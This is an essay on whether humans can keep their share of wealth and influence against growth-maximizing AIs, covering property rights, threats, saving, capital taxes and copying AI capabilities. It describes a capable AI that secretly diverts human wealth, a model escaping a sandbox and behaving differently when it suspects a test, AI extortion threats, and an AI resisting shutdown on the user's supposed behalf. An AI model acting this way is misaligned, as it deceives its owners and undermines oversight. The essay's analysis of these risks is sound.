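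Dai thought the assumption made more sense as a goal to work toward than as a belief. Christiano partly agreed, and uses it to set a standard for aligned AI. An AI would meet this standard if it let people keep their share of flexible influence, even if it didn't know what they ultimately value, since people could work that out later.

### What copying needs from property rights

The example of the two bank accounts assumes that the bank will pay both owners. Copying doesn't stop seizures. Suppose humans begin with 99 percent of all wealth and earn the same returns as AIs, but AIs take 2 percent of human holdings every year. The human share would fall to 50 percent in about 34 years. Humans couldn't prevent this by investing better if the AIs invested equally well.

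Taylor's theorem does not assume property rights. It would hold even if everyone stole, provided that everyone was equally good at stealing and equally easy to rob, and that theft never destroyed anything. Secure property rights make the symmetry assumption easier to satisfy, because people then have to match AIs only at producing and trading. But this requires courts and police to protect human owners as reliably as they protect AIs.

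They also have to prevent surprise attacks. In Taylor's game, all the players act at once, so nobody can remove the others before they move. If an AI could disable everyone else with one strike, nobody would be left to copy it. Humans might be able to strike first, but only if they knew the AI existed and what it was planning.

### When the total can change

Shares of wealth add up to 100 percent as long as any wealth is left, but competition for wealth need not be a unit-sum game, because people may also care about how much wealth there is in total, whether anyone survives, and what their rivals do with their part. If they do, a strategy that would keep their share can do them more harm than good.

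Waste doesn't always affect shares. Dai gives an example in which two players each own half of one galaxy and burn resources to race for another. Each player's part of the new galaxy equals its part of the resources burned, so player A ends up with

(0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub>) + *c*<sub>A</sub> / (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)

where *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the amounts that A and B burn. If B burns 0.25, A's best choice is also to burn 0.25, and the same is true for B. They divide the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If neither had raced and they had simply split it, they would have had one galaxy each. Both players kept a half share, but they destroyed a quarter of what they could have had.

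Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* treats this kind of waste separately from failures of strategy-stealing. Both players would rather avoid the race, so they have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology might help them keep it. The problem is harder when one side has an advantage that the other can't or won't copy.

Dai uses another game to show how such an advantage can arise. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A would like to win but would be fairly content if B won. B cares only about winning.

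| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, A wins with probability 0.6, and otherwise both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B gets the same choices and wins with probability 0.6 by pressing. If both pass, each wins with probability 0.5.

To see what A should do, start with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, while passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing. So B will press. A can work this out in advance and compare the options:

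- Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- Passing lets B press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
- Surrendering is worth 2.

A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. A had the same button and could have used it first, but A had more to lose from a disaster, because it would also rule out B's victory, which A values at 2.

Small changes to the game show where B's advantage comes from. If A valued B's victory at zero, A would press, and B's expected payoff would be zero. If instead B valued A's victory at 2, both players would pass, and each would have an expected payoff of 2.5. So concern for the other player is a disadvantage only when the other player doesn't share it. B's advantage also depends on the possibility of disaster. If the other player won whenever the player who pressed failed to win, then with the original payoffs A would press and win 60 percent of the time.

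People who thought a future run by growth-maximizers was worthless would have no reason to surrender in a game like this. Those who disliked that future but thought it much better than extinction would be at a disadvantage, because a growth-maximizer that saw no difference between extinction and a human victory could exploit their caution.

Lukas Finnveden, whose work on value lock-in Assadi used, commented on Christiano's essay that small groups can also gain by leaving others to pay for things that benefit everyone. Suppose humans own 99 units of wealth and an AI owns 1, and the humans spend 10 units to prevent a disaster that would have ruined both. The humans now own 89 units, and the AI's share has risen from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent although it did nothing. If the humans copied the AI and did nothing, they would keep their share, but the world might not survive. One such expense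 barely changes the shares, but a majority that paid for all of the world's safety would see its share steadily shrink.

The unit-sum assumption can still be useful despite these examples. For someone who cares mostly about the very long run, nearly everything worth having is in distant galaxies, and rivals on Earth can do little to change their number. The assumption may be roughly right except where somebody could destroy a large part of the total. That exception is important because a group can profit from the power to destroy without ever using it.

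### Threats

Christiano gives an example of what he calls value-sensitive bargaining, in which the result depends on what the parties want as well as what they own. Agents who value X have 99 percent of the world's resources, and agents who value Y have 1 percent. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it.

Whether the X-agents should give in depends on the probability *q* that the Y-agents will carry out the threat. Giving in leaves the X-agents with 50 percent of the world. Refusing leaves them with 99 percent if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it isn't, or 99(1 − *q*) percent on average. They do better by giving in if *q* is above 49/99, or about one half. If the Y-agents demand only enough to bring their total share to 10 percent, the threshold falls to 9/99, or about 9 percent.

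The X-agents can't usefully copy this threat. They could threaten to destroy the world unless the Y-agents handed over everything, but they would gain only 1 percent of it if the threat worked. They would also be harder to believe, because they would lose 99 percent of the world by carrying out the threat, while the Y-agents would lose only 1 percent. An AI that didn't need air or food could make even more threats, because it could survive disasters that would kill its human rivals.

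One reply is that sensible parties should reach a deal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who observed that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiating to fighting, and should agree on a split close to each side's chance of winning. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything two states own, and the stronger state has a 90 percent chance of winning the rest. Fighting gives the stronger state 72 percent of the original total on average and the weaker state 8 percent. Both do better if they divide everything 90 to 10 without fighting.

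Although this is a good reason to expect fewer wars, it gives little reason to expect that groups will keep their shares. Fearon's deal reflects each side's chance of winning a war, which may be very different from the share it owned before. Dai's button game also ended efficiently. Nobody took a risk, and no other result would have been better for both players, but the more cautious player still lost. Dai also doubts that coordination will become easy, even in the long run.

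Bargaining can also fail. People may misjudge whether a threat is a bluff, and someone who has promised to carry it out may feel bound to do so. The essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, warns that threats may be hard to prevent. If people carried them out, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is but can imagine it being "a big deal."

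Enforcement protects a group's share better than bargaining does. Secure property rights would rule out extortion as well as theft, because a payment made under threat isn't made by consent. Christiano notes that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying it. If the majority held 99 percent of the world's wealth, spending 1 percent of its wealth on inspections and policing would nearly match everything the minority owned.

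How well this works depends on the weapons available. If destroying the world took an army, a group with 1 percent of the resources would rarely be able to threaten it. If one laboratory could do it with an engineered virus, the majority would have to find the laboratory in time, and might fail even if it outspent the minority. The majority would also have to agree on who should pay for the search.

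A majority strong enough to prevent extortion could also use that strength for other purposes. Forethought worries that majorities might ban what some minorities value most, and compares this to rich countries' bans on psychedelic drugs, which some hedonists would count among the best goods money can buy. Minorities, including human minorities that had never threatened anyone, would then depend on the majority's restraint.

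## The view that secure ownership favours the most patient

A government that protects everyone's property can stop theft and extortion, but people will still spend different amounts. If nobody loses property and all owners earn the same return because they have equally good AI advisers, the shares can change only through *c* in the share equation, the fraction of its wealth that each group spends. The saving gap is the difference in growth between two groups that comes only from one spending a larger fraction of its wealth. If two groups each start with half the world's wealth and one spends two percentage points more of its wealth each year, the share of the group that spends more falls to 10 percent in about 110 years.

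In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that under full automation, gaps like this would determine who owns nearly everything.

### Why wages would stop spreading wealth

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, building more machines makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable. If owners double the number of machines and the rent on each falls by 60 percent, the owners' total income falls by a fifth. Workers benefit, so saving by the rich has tended to limit its own effect on inequality. The essay cites a review of 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the American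 economy.

If robots could do every job, production would not require human workers. If owners doubled the number of robots and the rent on each fell by 10 percent, the owners' income would rise by 80 percent. As the number of robots grew, the owners' share of all income would approach 100 percent. People might still work, even for high pay, but wages would be a tiny part of total income.

Wages also help people who start with nothing to catch up. Young workers save part of their pay, and poor countries grow quickly when they import machines that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect both effects to fade. A child's wealth would then depend on what the parents owned and how much of it they passed on. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes,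 which would gain little value from automation.

In Trammell and Patel's account, the people who end up owning most of the world's wealth are those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the "Kelly rule", and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Starting wealth sets only the initial shares, which saving and investing well then change every year. Economists have long studied both saving and investing.

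### The most patient household

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if households differed in patience, the thrifty would end up owning all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence. Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

Economists measure impatience with a discount rate, *ρ*. A household with a *ρ* of 3 percent values satisfaction next year about 3 percent less than the same satisfaction now. It adds to its wealth when capital returns more than 3 percent and runs its wealth down when capital returns less. Suppose a second household has a *ρ* of 5 percent. While the return is 6 percent, both save. Their saving adds machines, and because the number of workers is fixed, the return falls. At 4 percent the patient household is still saving, but the impatient one has begun to sell its capital. The economy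 settles at a return of 3 percent, with the patient household owning all the capital. Becker assumes that households can't borrow against their future wages, so the impatient household still has its wages to live on.

However small the difference in patience, the more patient household owns everything in the final state. But the proof concerns only that state, and if the discount rates were 3 percent and 3.01 percent, the economy might take thousands of years to get close to it.

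Under full automation, the impatient household would have almost no wages to fall back on. The return on capital might also never fall to 3 percent, because robots would stay useful as they multiplied. Both households could then grow richer forever, with the patient one growing faster. In the simplest case, where each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, a household spends a fraction *ρ* of its wealth every year. The patient household then saves two percentage points more of its wealth each year than the impatient one, whatever the return on capital.

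### Patience and accurate beliefs

Owners also differ in how well they predict the future. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among investors with the same discount rate, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a "survival index":

index = ln *β* − *I*

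Here *β* is the value an investor puts on satisfaction in the next period, as a fraction of its value now, so a patient investor's *β* is close to 1. *I* measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. If *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the true probability of event *j* and *q*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability the investor gives it, then

*I* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub> ln(*p*<sub>*j*</sub>/*q*<sub>*j*</sub>)

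This is zero when the investor is right about everything and positive otherwise. In Blume and Easley's model, consumption shrinks toward zero for any investor whose index is below the highest.

Suppose investors bet each round on a fair coin, and one with a *β* of 0.99 believes that heads comes up 60 percent of the time. This mistake gives an *I* of 0.020 and an index of −0.030. A well-informed investor with a *β* of 0.98 has an index of −0.020 and will end up with all of the mistaken investor's money. But a well-informed investor with a *β* of 0.96 has an index of −0.041 and will lose everything to the mistaken one. The mistake slows the growth of an investor's wealth about as much as spending another 2 percent of it every round.

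So if everyone could get equally accurate predictions from AI advisers, patience alone would decide who survived.

These results assume complete markets, meaning that people can bet on, or insure against, every possible event. In such markets, investors with wrong beliefs lose money because they keep making bad bets with better-informed people. When some of these bets aren't available, a mistake can be an advantage. Blume and Easley mention an overly optimistic investor who saves too much and comes to dominate the market. If a single fund is the only investment, everyone earns the same return regardless of what they expect. An optimist who overestimates the fund's return might spend 2 percent of wealth a year while a realist spends 4 percent, so the optimist's share of total wealth rises.

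The results also require total resources to be bounded or to grow slowly, and Blume and Easley warn that they may fail in an economy that grows quickly. This matters a great deal for a world of self-replicating robots. In standard models without risk, a household's spending grows each year at the rate

(*r* − *ρ*)/*θ*

where *θ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. Suppose capital returns 30 percent. A household with a *ρ* of 3 percent and a *θ* of 2 lets its spending grow by 13.5 percent a year, while one with a *ρ* of 6 percent and a *θ* of 1 lets it grow by 24 percent. The first household cares more about the future, but it expects to be so rich later that it sees little reason to wait. It spends 16.5 percent of its wealth each year, and the second spends only 6 percent. When growth is fast, then, the winners are the people who save most, who may not be the people who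 discount the future least. Trammell and Patel allow for this by counting anyone who saves a lot as patient.

### How much to risk

People who save equally and know the same facts can still end up with very different wealth if they take different risks. Investors who follow the Kelly rule choose the investments that maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. Sandroni cites an earlier theorem by Blume and Easley that if everyone saves in the same way, investors who follow this rule eventually hold all the wealth.

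Suppose you can bet repeatedly on a coin that you know lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a winning bet pays as much as you staked. For an even-money bet, the Kelly rule is to stake a fraction of your money equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20 percent each time. The table shows what happens to one dollar over 100 bets.

| Fraction staked each time | Average result over all possible runs | Result with 60 wins and 40 losses |
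|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.70 | $2.40 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $50 | $7.49 |
| 50% | $13,800 | $0.03 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

Staking everything gives by far the highest average, but that average comes entirely from the minuscule chance of winning all 100 bets. Someone who stakes half has about a 70 percent chance of losing most of the money within 100 bets, and is almost certain to lose most of it if the betting goes on long enough. Someone who stakes 5 percent is safe but falls steadily behind the Kelly bettor.

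Even an AI that cared only about growth would almost certainly end up with nothing if it maximized its expected resources, because it would take the bet in the bottom row. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, the probability that Kelly-like investors own at least 99 percent of the world approaches one over time. The same is true of any other fraction short of the whole.

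People with other values can copy this rule as easily as anyone if they can tolerate the swings in their wealth, but it isn't the best rule for everyone. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who start out far behind and want a noticeable share of the future should take unusually large risks, even though most of them would go broke, because they have no other hope of catching up.

### Binding one's heirs

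An heir who spends the family fortune can undo generations of saving. In the past, such a family could work its way back up. Trammell and Patel think that under full automation it almost never could, so rich families would try harder to restrict their descendants' spending. Some already use trusts that limit how quickly heirs can spend the money they receive. AI managers could make these restrictions stricter, since an AI may be easier to commit to a policy than a person is.

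Charitable foundations could also increase their share of wealth by spending slowly. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this minimum would matter little once interest rates were many times higher. It would not stop a foundation from growing at those rates, but the foundation's holdings would still halve about every 14 years relative to those of an owner who spent nothing, whatever rate of return both earned.

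### When spending costs a share only once

Christiano lists people's wish to spend money on things other than the long-term future as one of the exceptions to strategy-stealing. He thinks it may give unaligned AIs a "one-time advantage" but won't keep reducing the human share. Wei Dai doubted this, and added that even a one-time loss could be very large if people cared too little about the long term and would regret that on reflection. Trammell and Patel's argument implies that the loss compounds, though whether it does depends on how people spend.

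Suppose humans own 99 units of wealth and a growth-maximizer owns 1. The humans put a tenth of their wealth into a fund for the far future, reinvest everything the fund earns, and spend the rest however they like. The fund starts with 9.9 units and the growth-maximizer with 1, so the fund has 91 percent of their combined wealth. If both earn the same return, the fund will still have 91 percent in a thousand years.

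If the humans set up no fund and instead spend 2 percent of their wealth each year, they have more for the first century than the fund would have given them. Their share falls to the same 91 percent after 115 years, to half after 230 and to about 1 percent after 460. Spending nine-tenths of their wealth at once would have left them with more in the long run than spending 2 percent every year.

Christiano is right if each group sets aside a fund and reinvests all of it, but not if a group keeps spending a fraction of its wealth every year. People who discount the future at a steady rate have no separate fund for distant times. At a 2 percent rate, they in effect reserve only about 1 percent of their present wealth for everything more than 230 years from now.

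Living well need not cause a compounding loss. If a household starts with wealth *W*<sub>0</sub>, earns a return *r* and spends a fixed amount *a* each year, its wealth after *t* years is

*W*(*t*) = (*W*<sub>0</sub> − *a*/*r*)*e*<sup>*rt*</sup> + *a*/*r*

A household with $10 million that earns 10 percent and spends $100,000 a year has an *a*/*r* of $1 million. In the long run it does as well as a growth-maximizer that started with $9 million, so its relative position falls by a tenth in total. At a 30 percent return it would lose only about 3 percent. It could even raise its spending every year, as long as the annual percentage increase stayed below its rate of return. With a 10 percent return and spending that rose by 5 percent a year, the total loss would be a fifth.

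The loss compounds only when spending keeps up with wealth. Trammell and Patel note that richer people have tended to save a larger share of their income, even among the very rich. This gives some reason to hope that large fortunes would suffer mostly one-time losses. Small fortunes are at greater risk. A household starting with $800,000, earning no wages and spending the same $100,000 a year would run out of money in about 16 years.

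A patient human who values something other than growth can match a growth-maximizer for as long as the human is willing to wait. Someone who wants to build a thousand concert halls in the year 2500 can reinvest every dollar until then and keep the same share of wealth as an equally rich growth-maximizer. Paying for the concert halls will then reduce that share, but the person will have what they were saving for. Selection among savers therefore favors people who put off spending, whatever they eventually want to buy.

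A growth-maximizer has no reason to spend early, but a person, or the person's grandchildren, may abandon a plan to save at any time. Christiano also worries that people won't understand or care about the long-term future, and that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Doubts about the premises

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that wages would ever become negligible. That could happen if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing much faster than labor forever. The second possibility requires the return on new machines to stay high enough, no matter how many exist, to compensate savers for waiting and for the falling value of the machines they already own. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value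 a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers also want 3 percent for waiting, machines must earn more than 33 percent a year, forever. Otherwise capital stops growing, perhaps with owners receiving 70 or 80 percent of all income and workers the rest.

This hurdle may be lower than it looks, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also lets investors buy better ones with their next dollar. Albrecht's objection also applies more to income than to ownership. If capital stopped growing and workers kept a quarter of all income, the economy would resemble Becker's, in which the most patient household still owns all the capital. Wages would make everyone else much better off without increasing their share of ownership.

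The technology analyst Ben Thompson gives a different reason to expect people to keep earning wages in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. Only about 1 percent do now, and the rest found work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects people to keep paying for art, companionship and entertainment because humans provide them. Trammell and Patel reply that automation doesn't have to replace every job, as long as the alternative it provides is good enough that people don't shift most of their spending to human work as everything else gets cheaper.

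Thompson also asks why ownership would matter if robots could give everyone everything they wanted. This is a reasonable point about comfort, but it doesn't address the concern that owners would hold political power and control the far future. Thompson suspects that property law would not survive such changes in its present form.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts the argument's logic but objects to its unstated premise that humans will remain the main owners of capital. If AIs could own property, the ones told to seek the highest returns would end up with it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that patient people will inherit the future, because an AI that reinvests everything is as patient as any saver can be. Under secure ownership, the most patient human families might outgrow all other humans and still lose share to AIs.

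### Taxing the patient

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. A small example shows how taxes could stop the drift in shares. Take two groups with equal numbers of people, one of which spends nothing while the other spends 2 percent of its wealth a year. Without a tax, the first group eventually owns nearly everything. Now let the government tax all wealth at 2 percent a year and pay out the money equally to every person. If both groups add the payments to their savings, the first group's share *s* changes at the rate

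d*s*/d*t* = 0.02*s*(1 − *s*) − 0.02(*s* − ½)

This reaches zero when *s* is about 71 percent, and the shares then stop changing. A 1 percent tax would stop the drift at about 81 percent.

The tax would also slow growth. When robots do all the work, an economy grows by adding robots, so anything that discourages saving lowers the growth rate. For this reason the economist Tom Holden prefers a tax on consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would do less damage, but they note that capital would still eventually become completely concentrated. Mowshowitz points out that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense. A growth-maximizer would therefore pay almost nothing under such a tax, while people would be taxed on what they spent on things like food and holidays.

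Albrecht argues that taxing capital would hurt workers for as long as wages mattered. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax and the government takes half of their returns, they will stop building machines once the return before tax falls below 8 percent. Workers would have fewer machines to work with, so their wages would fall. A treaty among all governments wouldn't prevent this, because savers could still escape the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

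This is a good objection to taxing ordinary savers, but a weaker one to taxing growth-maximizers. They have no use for their money except investing it, so they would keep investing even at a low after-tax return. If they could not move their wealth abroad, a tax would slow their growth without making them save less.

Trammell and Patel also suggest heavy taxes on large inheritances, with subsidies for small ones. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they spend themselves. About half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on wealth do. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich may stop dying if AI cures aging, and AIs needn't die, which would leave few inheritances to tax.

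A government could instead require everyone to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This would act directly on *c* by preventing anyone from saving everything. But officials would have to decide what counts as spending, and a company could call its research "spending" and use the results to grow. Mowshowitz also expects enormous waste, since owners who wanted nothing would have to use up resources just to obey the law.

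If governments limited inequality between people, selection could still favour groups that have more children. Trammell and Patel expect these groups would gain a larger share of wealth, because each child would receive roughly as much as any other. If the law gave AIs the same payments as people, an AI that made many copies of itself could gain far more this way than any human family.

All of these taxes are hard to collect if capital can leave. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes wealth taxes, reports that most countries that had them have repealed them, and that those still in force are widely avoided and expensive to administer. Automation could make the problem worse. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the old machines where they are but puts all new investment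 in the other country. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if the interest rate is 5 percent, and after a year if it is 100 percent. Robot factories also would not need to be near skilled workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to the open sea or outer space.

Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the income they produce, which is now a small part of total income. Other countries can also put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report their American customers. Such threats work because today's tax havens have small economies. In an automated world, a country that attracted most of the new capital might soon outgrow all the others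 combined and become strong enough to threaten them in return. Trammell and Patel's main hope is that AI will make it easier to catch governments that break a tax treaty and to make threats of punishment believable.

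## Whether the winning AI capabilities can be copied

Saving protects a group's share only if the group also earns about as high a return as everyone else. A family that reinvested every dollar would still lose share to a growth-maximizer with better AI, because the growth-maximizer's *r* in the share equation would be higher.

Four obstacles could keep people from earning the same returns. The most capable AIs may pursue aims of their own. AIs may serve some goals better than others, especially goals where success is easy to check. Companies and governments can keep the best systems to themselves. And large owners may earn more per dollar than small ones, even with the same AI.

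### AIs with aims of their own

Unlike a copied factory, a copied AI may pursue its own goals instead of those of whoever copied it. Christiano worries most about this failure.

Suppose an unaligned AI owns 1 percent of all wealth and earns 30 percent a year on it. Humans own the rest and can choose between two AIs to manage it. One is as capable as the unaligned AI but secretly diverts 10 percent of human holdings to unaligned AIs each year. The other is aligned but earns only 15 percent. The human share of wealth falls to half in about seven years with the capable AI, because the unaligned AIs reinvest what they take, and in about 31 years with the aligned one. The capable AI still looks like the better choice at first, because human wealth grows by 20 percent a year under it. People might not notice the diversion in time, because they would be getting richer faster than ever before.

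AI companies already test for this kind of behavior. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic gave its newest model, Mythos 5.2, more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment that the AI should stay inside. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. An AI that behaved well only when it suspected a test could get the same score as an aligned one.

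Unaligned AIs may have an alignment problem too. An AI that builds a more capable successor has to make sure that the successor shares its aims, or it will lose control of its wealth. If alignment were hard for everyone, the difficulty would slow cautious AIs as well as cautious people. It might not slow a growth-maximizer as much, since wanting only to grow is a simple aim that many different successors could share.

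### Goals that are easy to check

Developers train AIs partly by rewarding good results, which works best when they can tell what a good result is. An AI can learn from millions of examples which decisions raise profits, but teaching it which decisions make a town a better place to live is much harder. Several of Christiano's exceptions to strategy-stealing come from this difference. It could also affect alignment research, if AIs helped people fix the failures people can measure but did much less about the ones they can't.

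Organizations have similar trouble. Shareholders can see from a fund's accounts whether the manager made money, but the trustees of a charity for lonely people have no figure as clear. Simple goals also make alliances easier. Investors who want only to grow their wealth can pool it and divide the profits in proportion to what each put in, while groups that want a just society must first agree on what justice requires.

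However, people can compete without training an AI to pursue justice. They can gather money now, which is easy to check, and decide later how to use it. They would then notice the problem mainly at the end, if AIs that were excellent at making money turned out to be poor at spending it well. This would reduce what people got for their wealth, but not their share of total wealth.

Owners can also change their minds, and some values may be easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits. Suppose that each year, AIs arguing for growth win over the owners of 2 percent of the wealth held for other values, while AIs arguing for other values win over 1 percent of the wealth held for growth. If nobody spends anything and all wealth earns the same return, the share *s* held for other values changes at the rate

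d*s*/d*t* = −0.02*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*)

This reaches zero when *s* is one third. The other values end up with a third of all wealth whether they started with 99 percent or 10 percent. Secure property rights offer no protection, because nobody loses anything against their will.

The outcome is worse if an AI's values are locked in, because no argument could change them and wealth would move only toward the AI. If 2 percent of the wealth held for other values moved each year, that share would halve about every 35 years. Few people seem likely to adopt growth as their only aim, but a persuasive AI could get the same result by talking them into handing over their wealth, as Christiano fears.

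### Serving a user who can't follow the plan

In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised a problem that would remain even if people could build aligned AI. An unaligned AI can plan directly for its own goals, far into the future. The aligned AI that Christiano has in mind defers to its user, who may not understand such plans. Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI, who can tell that the opponent is getting into better positions but can't do anything about it except let another AI choose all the moves.

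Christiano replied that users wouldn't need to give instructions as detailed as chess moves. They could ask an AI to make money for them and keep them in control of the company and its profits. Even an AI that knew nothing else about its user could look for plans useful for many different long-term goals, then ask the user what to do with the results.

In earlier writing, a user's "short-term preferences" were narrow wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected that Christiano meant narrow wishes when arguing that AIs serving these preferences were safe, but much broader ones when arguing that the AIs could compete. Christiano answered that the AIs with narrow aims were only a step in training. The AI that people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI and would know as much about the value of different resources as an unaligned AI did. It would also serve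 what users would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say they want now.

This raised the question of whether an AI would let its user turn it off. An AI that followed its user's considered wishes would resist if it concluded that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, even when they want to shut it down. Christiano accepted that people's considered wishes might not favor a corrigible AI, and suggested making AIs accept correction anyway as a safeguard, but the two did not reach agreement.

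Dai's chess example may be less discouraging than it seems, because a player who lets an AI choose every move can still see who won. Someone who lets an AI run a business can check the bank balance, provided the bank's records are honest. Control is harder to check, because an AI might spend years building up a company's reputation, political connections and unfinished technologies, and the owner might have no way to tell whether they would be useful to anyone but the AI. Deferring to the user should therefore be a small disadvantage when the plan is simply to make money, but it could be a much larger one when the plan depends on kinds of power that the user can't judge.

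### An AI that serves any goal equally well

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, the AI researcher Evan Hubinger treats strategy-stealing as a property of a single AI. An AI has this property if it is about equally good at all the goals people might give it. To compare very different goals, Hubinger adapts a common measure of success from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Imagine a process that picks actions at random, favoring simple ones over complicated ones. Now rank the actions by how well they serve a goal *U*. A system called a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of this ranking. Let *q*\* be the smallest fraction for which the quantilizer does at least as well as the AI model *M*. The model's optimization power for that goal is then

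opt<sub>*U*</sub>(*M*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *q*\*

The result is measured in bits. An AI that performs as well as a random pick from the best 1/8 of actions has 3 bits, and one that matches a random pick from the best 1/1,024 has 10. Each extra bit halves the size of that top group. Because the measure uses ranks, it can compare performance on a hard goal with performance on an easy one.

Let train(*U*) be the AI that a training method produces for goal *U*, and let *Y* be the set of goals that people might want AIs to pursue. Hubinger calls the method compatible with strategy-stealing if

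standard deviation of opt<sub>*U*</sub>(train(*U*)) over all *U* in *Y*

is small.

His example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who wants the company to make money but also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Suppose he has an AI that always tries to do what he asks, but has 10 bits of optimization power for profits and only 3 for improving the world. He might give it a lot of money and influence because it is so good at making profits, without realizing that his other values will lose out. Even if he did realize this, competitors with similar AIs might leave him little choice. Google could keep its full share of wealth, so a measure of who owns what would not show this loss.

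A reader pointed out that the definition ignores differences in how much code it takes to describe each goal. An AI with its goal written into its program could therefore get uneven scores even if its planning worked equally well for every goal. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this. The definition also leaves out competitiveness, since an AI with 1 bit of optimization power for every goal would meet it perfectly and still lose to any serious rival. To keep their share, people need an AI that works equally well for every goal and is about as powerful as the best one in use.

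### What a delay costs

Even a perfectly even-handed AI helps only those who can get it. The copy lag is the time between a leader's first use of a capability and the moment others can use an equally good one. Suppose the leader's wealth grows at a steady continuous rate *g*, and a follower's wealth takes the same path *L* years later. If *W* is the wealth each starts from, the leader has *We*<sup>*gt*</sup> at time *t* and the follower has *We*<sup>*g*(*t* − *L*)</sup>. Dividing the second by the first gives

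follower's wealth / leader's wealth = *e*<sup>−*gL*</sup>

Time cancels out, so the follower's wealth stays behind the leader's by a constant proportion. The table gives the ratio between them for several growth rates. At 100 percent continuous growth, wealth multiplies by about 2.7 every year.

| Continuous growth per year | Follower three months behind | Follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
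| 10% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 200% | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 400% | 0.37 | 0.14 |

If growth accelerates, the ratio keeps falling even though the lag stays the same. At any moment it depends on how much the leader has grown during the last *L* years:

ratio = exp(−∫<sub>*t*−*L*</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *g*(*u*) d*u*)

In an extreme case, the leader's wealth is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), which would become infinite at date *T*. No real economy could reach infinite wealth, but one might follow such a path for a while. A follower three months behind would have 80 percent of the leader's wealth a year before *T*, half three months before and a quarter one month before.

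A short lag does little harm to a group that starts with most of the wealth. Suppose humans start with 99 units of wealth and a growth-maximizer with 1, and human wealth then runs three months behind. At 100 percent growth, the human share falls from 99 percent to 98.7 percent and stays there. The lag would reduce the share to 50 percent only if *gL* reached ln(99), or about 4.6. With a three-month lag, the leader's wealth would have to double about every two weeks.

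These results assume that followers find the same opportunities the leader did. If the leader has already taken the best factory sites or bought the underpriced stocks, followers will earn less on each dollar, and this gap in returns will compound for as long as it lasts. For example, when two AIs trade in the same market, the better one can get the profitable trades every day. In such cases, a three-month lag costs far more than the table shows.

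### How far behind the copies are

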